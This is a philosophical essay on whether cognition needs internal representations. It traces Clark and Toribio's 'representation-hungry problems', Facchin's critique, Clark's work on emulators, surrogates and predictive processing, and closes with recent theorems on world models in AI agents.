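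These cases show that an absent target does not imply absent information, which corrects the way Clark and Toribio defined hungry problems. But Benedetta is a less convincing example than the wasps. The signs at the station are equally available to every passenger, so it must be a difference between the passengers that leads Benedetta to the cathedral and someone else to a football match. Facchin considers a related objection, that she must select and interpret the signs. He replies that this is a request for a non-representational explanation of her behaviour, which he does not have to provide because he is not arguing that representations don't exist.

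Clark and Toribio also probably do not need such a general premise. They were opposing the conclusion that all cognition can do without representations, and one substantial class of cases where the surroundings lack the information is enough to make that conclusion premature. Dreaming seems to be such a case, and so does recalling an event with nothing around to prompt the memory. Facchin sets dreaming aside in a footnote as exceptional, and says that individual counterexamples cannot restore a premise about what is typical. That is true, but a theory of all cognition must also cover exceptional cases.

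### Rocks, mines and hidden units

Facchin also gives an example in which nobody has added signs or labels to the surroundings. In 1988 Paul Gorman and Terrence Sejnowski trained networks to tell from sonar echoes whether a sound had bounced off a rock or a mine-like metal cylinder. No single feature of an echo distinguishes the two, but a network with no hidden layer, only direct connections from inputs to outputs, classified the echoes with what Facchin calls a high degree of accuracy. Researchers usually look for a network's representations in the activity of its hidden layers, so he concludes that this network solved a representation-hungry problem without representations. He does not count the connections as representations, because they stay fixed while the network runs and each helps classify many different things.

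Gorman and Sejnowski also trained networks with hidden units, which did better. When they divided the echoes at random into training and test sets, the network without hidden units classified about 77% of new echoes correctly, compared with about 85% for a network with 12 hidden units. When they made sure that the training set included echoes from every angle, the figures were about 73% and 90%, so the network with hidden units made almost two thirds fewer errors.

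This result fits Clark and Toribio's view fairly well. A network without a hidden layer can only add up its inputs, giving each a fixed weight. To the extent that this separates rocks from mines, the echo already contains the difference in a fairly simple form, and the problem is not very representation-hungry. No such network can solve the same-or-different problem. A hidden layer, which regroups the inputs, helps where the simple method fails on the echoes, as Clark and Toribio would expect. Facchin can still say that 77% is far above chance, and that the example proves the echo contains a good deal of usable information.

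### Perception and movement as hungry problems

Facchin's last argument is that anti-representationalists have met the challenge even if the premise is true. Many representationalists think that visual input is ambiguous, as with the near and distant boxes that look the same size, so no signal uniquely identifies what is there. They also think feedback from a moving body reaches the brain too late to control fast actions, so the brain must rely on predictions. By Clark and Toribio's definition, the things people see are therefore abstract and their own moving bodies are in effect absent, which makes ordinary perception and movement representation-hungry. But Clark and Toribio conceded that robots like Allen perceive and move without representations. Facchin concludes that representationalists must regard the challenge as already met.

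Clark and Toribio conceded only that particular robots and simulated insects manage their tasks without representations, and engineers can choose tasks and sensors that avoid the difficulties Facchin describes. Allen's sonar measures distance directly, so the robot does not need to determine whether an obstacle is small and near or large and far away. Its success does not show that human vision, which does face that ambiguity, works the same way.

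Facchin expects representationalists to reply that Clark and Toribio really meant complex or detached thinking, and he criticises a 2025 paper by James Grayot for reinterpreting the challenge this way. He is right that complexity is not part of their definition. He adds that anti-representationalists have also offered accounts of complex cases, including pretence, arithmetic, imagination and decision-making. His examples for imagination and decision-making include the rod experiment, whose model leaves out the part of the task that seemed to need a representation.

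## How Clark's position on internal models developed

Clark kept writing about representation-hungry problems for more than twenty years, and in 2005 he withdrew part of the 1994 argument. He changed his view of what internal models do and which tasks need them, but he never claimed that minds could do without them.

### Dynamics and representation together

By the time of his book *Being There* (1997), Clark thought Haugeland's definition of representation too strict. His example was a group of neurons in a rat's brain that encode which way its head is pointing. The neurons form a systematic scheme, and the rat uses the information when it runs a maze. But they receive continuous signals from the body and might not work without them, so Haugeland's first condition seems to exclude them.

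In Clark's own definition, a theory is representationalist if it describes whole systems of identifiable inner states or processes whose function is to carry specific types of information about the body or its surroundings (quoted in Shores 2013, a summary of the book's section "What is this Thing Called Representation?"). Correlation alone is not enough. The tides correlate with the moon's position, but neither evolution nor an engineer gave them the function of carrying information about it. Clark also kept the continuum from the 1994 paper.

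Clark also wanted to keep dynamical explanation. In *The Dynamical Challenge* (1997), he argued that dynamical and representational accounts of the same behaviour can complement each other. In *Embodiment* (1999), he was excited by the possibility that attractors and other dynamical patterns themselves carry content. He opposed only the radical thesis that scientists should study the mind without any representational or computational ideas. Support for that thesis came mostly from behaviour coupled to something present, a complaint he and Toribio had already made.

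The philosopher John Sutton joined Hooker (1998) and two other reviewers in a journal symposium on *Being There*, where he raised a difficulty about memory. Someone who remembers the hot afternoons of childhood is thinking about something absent, but may have no stored item that stands for those afternoons. The memory might form only during remembering, from scattered traces and present cues. Clark accepted this, replying that a stand-in can form when the thinker needs it.

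He then made a larger concession, that inner states might coordinate behaviour with absent things even if they were too complex for anyone to divide into parts with particular contents. This fills a gap in the 1994 paper, which allowed that a representation-free solution was conceivable but never described one. For example, a person could recognise the Pope's new bicycle even though no identifiable part of their brain activity stood for things the Pope owns. Clark bet that brains use inner models instead, because these are a more practical and efficient solution.

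### Predicting a movement before the feedback arrives

Clark worked out this bet with the philosopher Rick Grush in "Towards a Cognitive Robotics" (1999). Their main example is reaching for an object. Clark (1998), in *Embodiment and the Philosophy of Mind*, explains why reaching might need an inner model, even though it seems like a skill that doesn't. Signals about the arm's position take at least 200 to 500 milliseconds to affect the movement. (Researchers measured this by disrupting the signals with vibrators strapped to people's tendons and timing the change in the movement.) Yet people make corrections that seem to depend on such signals within the first 70 milliseconds.

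Chemical plants have a similar problem, because by the time a sensor shows that a reaction is going wrong, it can be too late to correct it. Engineers often add an emulator, a circuit that predicts the feedback. In the case of reaching it would work like this:

1. The brain sends a command to the arm and a copy of the command to the emulator.
2. The emulator combines the copy with the previous state of the arm and predicts what the arm's signals will be.
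3. The brain uses the prediction to correct the movement before the real signals arrive.

There is some physiological evidence that the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, does this job. Clark and Grush added a conjecture from Grush's earlier work that the same circuit can run offline. If the commands went to the emulator but not to the muscles, the emulator would produce the sensations of a movement that never happens, and the person could experience this as imagining the movement.

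*Computational Thinkers*, a set of Clark's lecture slides, describes a robot that moved around wire-frame shapes in a simulated world while a network learned to predict its next view from its current view and motor command. The robot could then block its visual input, switch off its walking and run through a series of views as if it were circling a shape.

The evidence that people do the same is indirect. Mental rehearsal can improve sports skills, and the cerebellum is active during mental imagery. A single circuit with two uses could explain both findings, but so could two closely connected circuits.

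The emulator gave Clark a sharper test for representation. He distinguished weak stand-ins, which carry information about something and help to control behaviour, from strong ones, which can also guide behaviour when that thing is absent or doesn't exist. The arms of Watt's governor arguably pass the weak test, which is close to Bechtel's, but they fail the strong one because they are useless without an engine. Clark and Grush reserved "full-blooded" representation for stand-ins that can run without their targets. This brought back much of the strictness that Clark had just found excessive in Haugeland, though he left open whether a weaker sense of representation could cover cases like the rat's neurons.

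The emulator also changed Clark's account of where inner models come from. In 1994 the clearest cases were planning and imagining, which anti-representationalists could dismiss as late additions to a mind built for action. If Clark and Grush are right, inner models first served fast movement, where feedback arrives a fraction of a second too late. Planning then reused an existing circuit and required no great evolutionary leap.

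*Computational Thinkers* uses simple simulated networks to answer a possible anti-representationalist objection, that an emulator is just one more dynamical system. In these networks, one unit tracks the angle of the elbow. Knowing what the unit stands for explains why it is connected as it is. It also explains why a very different circuit, even a look-up table, could replace it by supplying the same information. The equations for one of these circuits would not show what it has in common with the others.

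Gallagher, in *Are minimal representations still representations?*, argues that minimal representations of the kind Clark and others propose do not apply to action itself, and that self-organising dynamics explain action better. This argument is somewhat persuasive against the emulator during a real reach, when the emulator is part of a loop that includes the arm, but much less so for imagined movement, when the arm stays still.

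Clark did not think that simulated movement could explain all thought. *Embodiment* discusses METATOTO, a robot that could use a floor plan to stimulate its own sensors as if it were travelling, and then find its way to places it had never visited. Clark contrasted this with the question of whether American gun makers should be legally liable for knowingly making more guns than the legal market could absorb. It is hard to see how simulated sensations could settle that question. As the subject gets more abstract, either simulation stops helping or it becomes difficult to distinguish from the traditional inner models it was supposed to replace.

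### Sketches, numerals and words

In *Beyond the Flesh*, Clark (2005) took a different approach to representation-hungry problems and found the 1994 argument "less compelling than I once believed". He thought it conflated two properties: disengagement, which means thinking about something that is not there, and decontextualisation, which means thinking without rich, continuous interaction with one's immediate surroundings.

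A family planning next year's holiday can interact with a map and a calendar, though not with the holiday itself. The holiday's absence therefore doesn't rule out explaining their planning in terms of interaction, as it might seem to. Clark concluded that reasoning about absent things can be as local and embodied as catching a ball.

Clark called such props surrogate situations: real structures that stand in for some aspect of the situation a person is thinking about. Someone planning a barn door might make a rough drawing and use a dotted line, or a small stick, to show where a strut will go. The builder cannot follow Brooks's advice to use the world as its own best model, because the door does not exist yet. But the builder can look at the drawing, move the stick and look again, using the same skills of hand and eye that a real door would require.

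A surrogate is useful partly because it leaves out detail, and this seems to matter even to small children. In experiments by the psychologist Judy DeLoache, two- and three-year-olds saw a toy hidden in a model of a room and then had to find another toy hidden in the same place in the real room. They did better with a picture than with a scale model, and better with the model when it was behind glass. DeLoache suggests that the more a child can do with a model as an object, the harder it is to use it as a symbol.

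A surrogate also removes most of the time pressure. The builder can move the stick as slowly as she likes, whereas a tennis player has to keep up with the serve. The surrogate therefore fits dynamical explanation less well than Clark's argument might suggest, because many of the dynamicists' best examples depend on exact timing.

Clark's most striking example is an experiment by Sarah Boysen and colleagues. A chimpanzee saw two bowls with different amounts of fruit and pointed to one, which then went to another chimpanzee. To get the larger amount, it had to point to the smaller. The chimpanzees could not do this with fruit, but they could when the experimenters used numerals the animals had already learned. The problem was the presence of the fruit, which provoked an urge to point at the bigger pile. A numeral indicates the quantity without provoking that urge.

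Clark thinks that words help people in a similar way. In a study by Linda Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues, adults had to find a location by combining the shape of a room with another cue, such as the colour of a wall. They failed if they had to repeat speech from headphones at the same time, but not if they had to copy a rhythm with their hands. The philosopher Peter Carruthers takes this as evidence that the brain uses sentences as an inner code to combine information from separate systems. Clark suggests instead that people recall words as simple markers, which direct their attention to a combination of features they would otherwise miss. He points out that his account predicts the same failure, so the experiment does not show which account is right.

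*Beyond the Flesh* anticipates part of Facchin's argument about information in the surroundings, and it undermines the inference that embodied and dynamical explanations will not work if the target is absent. It does not show that thinkers can manage without stand-ins, because the dotted line is itself a stand-in, on paper instead of in the head. Something in the builder must also make her treat the line as a strut, and must have guided her hand when she first drew it.

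Some of Clark's own cases depend on what happens inside the head. Chimpanzees trained with plastic tags for "same" and "different" can learn to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. For instance, two identical cups match two identical shoes because the objects within each pair are the same. The experimenters suggest that the animals imagine the tag for each pair and then compare the images. Clark builds on this explanation, in which the imagined tags serve as surrogates.

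Clark speculated that newer brain circuits evolved or developed alongside such props and support slow, effortful thought, perhaps by building temporary representations. But he left "completely open" how scientists should understand these circuits. The only option he said he did not favour was explaining the new circuits in purely representational terms and the old ones in purely dynamical terms.

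### Predictive processing and a proposed peace

Ten years later Clark had a theory that covered both, called predictive processing. According to this theory, the brain has a generative model, which predicts sensory input from estimates of its causes. Differences between the predicted and actual input, called prediction errors, lead the brain to revise its estimates. The brain also estimates how reliable each signal is and gives more weight to the reliable ones. Action reduces errors too, because the body can move to produce the predicted sensations. The emulator predicted the results of a reach, and predictive processing extends the same idea to all perception and action.

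The model has many levels, and each learns a compressed way to predict the activity of the level below. Higher levels can therefore track patterns spread widely over space and time, such as people, elections and football matches. In *Predicting Peace* (2015), Clark says he would like to call these "nested compressions" internal representations.

The internal models in predictive processing have much in common with the modest representations that "Doing Without Representing?" described in 1994. Elections, like the Pope's possessions, have no characteristic shape or sound, so a state that tracks them has to group very different inputs together. Predictive processing also allows for what Clark and Toribio called dilation, since the same input can lead to different perceptions when the predictions differ.

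But the compressed, high-level states in Clark's 2015 account also generate predictions about what the senses will receive next. They are also much more common than those in "Doing Without Representing?". Clark and Toribio looked for representations mainly in representation-hungry problems and accepted that simpler behaviour might not need them. If predictive processing is correct, even picking up a cup involves an internal model, so whether a problem is representation-hungry no longer determines whether representations are involved.

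Clark considered whether one could tell the same story without a generative model. He warned against sweeping claims about what science may one day explain, but wrote that as things stand "I simply don't see how this is to be achieved". He argued that the model explains how complex loops through brain, body and world arise and why they succeed, and that without it there would be only a picture of those loops. This is the argument about the elbow unit on a larger scale, and it supports representations only as long as no rival account explains as much.

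Clark thought the two sides could now be reconciled. Enactivists, who hold that organisms bring forth a meaningful world through their own activity, had objected to inner pictures that mirror the world. Clark's generative model exists to guide action, and it relies on the body and the surroundings as much as possible. Daniel Williams defended the proposal in *Predictive Processing and the Representation Wars* (2017). He argued that the model represents by resemblance, somewhat as a map does, and that its contents depend on the organism's needs and abilities. Its purpose, he argued, is practical success rather than accuracy for its own sake. In his view, representations of this sort either avoid the usual objections or are compatible with them.

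Jelle Bruineberg, Kiverstein and Rietveld were not persuaded. In *The anticipating brain is not a scientist* (2018) they accept much of the mathematics behind predictive processing but deny that it describes a brain making inferences about hidden causes. They discuss two pendulum clocks that hang from the same beam and gradually synchronise. The movement of the beam explains the synchronisation without any inference, even though one could describe each clock as inferring what the other is doing.

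The comparison with the clocks shows that a system can behave as if it had a model without having one. But the clocks stay synchronised only while something connects them, whereas a person can close her eyes and imagine a room she left years ago. By Clark and Grush's test, only the person has a strong stand-in. The objection is therefore more serious for Clark's claim about everyday perception than for his claim about imagination.

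Clark later moved a little further towards his opponents. In *Representation Wars: Enacting an Armistice Through Active Inference* (2021), Axel Constant, Clark and the neuroscientist Karl Friston argue that the mathematics of active inference, a version of predictive processing centred on action, allows for both representational and non-representational processes. A system can use representations to work out what the alternatives would lead to and choose an action on that basis. It can also learn to let a cue trigger the action directly, without representations, as an experienced driver might stop at a red light.

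### Models learned through action

Generative AI also relies on models that predict data, but in *Generating meaning* (2024), Giovanni Pezzulo, Clark, Friston and others distinguish these models from those of animals. They describe the models in generative AI as passive, because the system did nothing to produce the data they learn from. An animal's model has to predict and control the results of the animal's own actions, so the animal constantly tests it by acting. Pezzulo and colleagues argue that this is essential for genuine understanding.

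The contrast suits a language model that has only learned to continue text better than it suits the AI agents of 2026, which run programs, read the error messages and try again. Developers also train these agents on the results of the agents' own actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes models that predict future observations and actions together. So a lack of action no longer separates AI in general from animals. But Pezzulo and colleagues also stress that an animal's predictions help keep its body alive. An agent that fails to repair a program has nothing comparable to lose. It is much harder to test whether understanding depends on having something like that at stake.

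In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) asked whether any agent that acts well enough must have a model. Their proof assumes that the agent can observe its environment completely, that the environment follows fixed probabilities, and that every state can be reached from every other. The agent must also perform nearly as well as possible on a wide range of goals, including goals with many steps.

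An observer can estimate how likely each action is to lead to each result from such an agent's choices alone. The observer offers the agent two goals, for example to get a certain result at most *k* times in *n* attempts, or to get it more than *k* times, and estimates the result's probability from the value of *k* at which the agent switches goals. The estimate improves with more competent agents and longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to environments that the agent can only partly observe.

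Richens and colleagues prove that an agent's policy, its way of choosing actions, contains the information needed to simulate the environment. That information alone is not a representation in Clark's sense, which requires identifiable inner states with the function of carrying it. The stricter test he shared with Grush also requires that those states can stand in for an absent target. In principle, a huge table listing the right action for every goal and situation would satisfy the theorem, although no entry would stand for a probability. No real agent could store such a table for a large environment, so a compact inner model is a plausible explanation of an agent's success there. To confirm it, researchers would have to look inside the agent for states that predict the results of actions, and check that the agent uses them to compare actions it has not taken.
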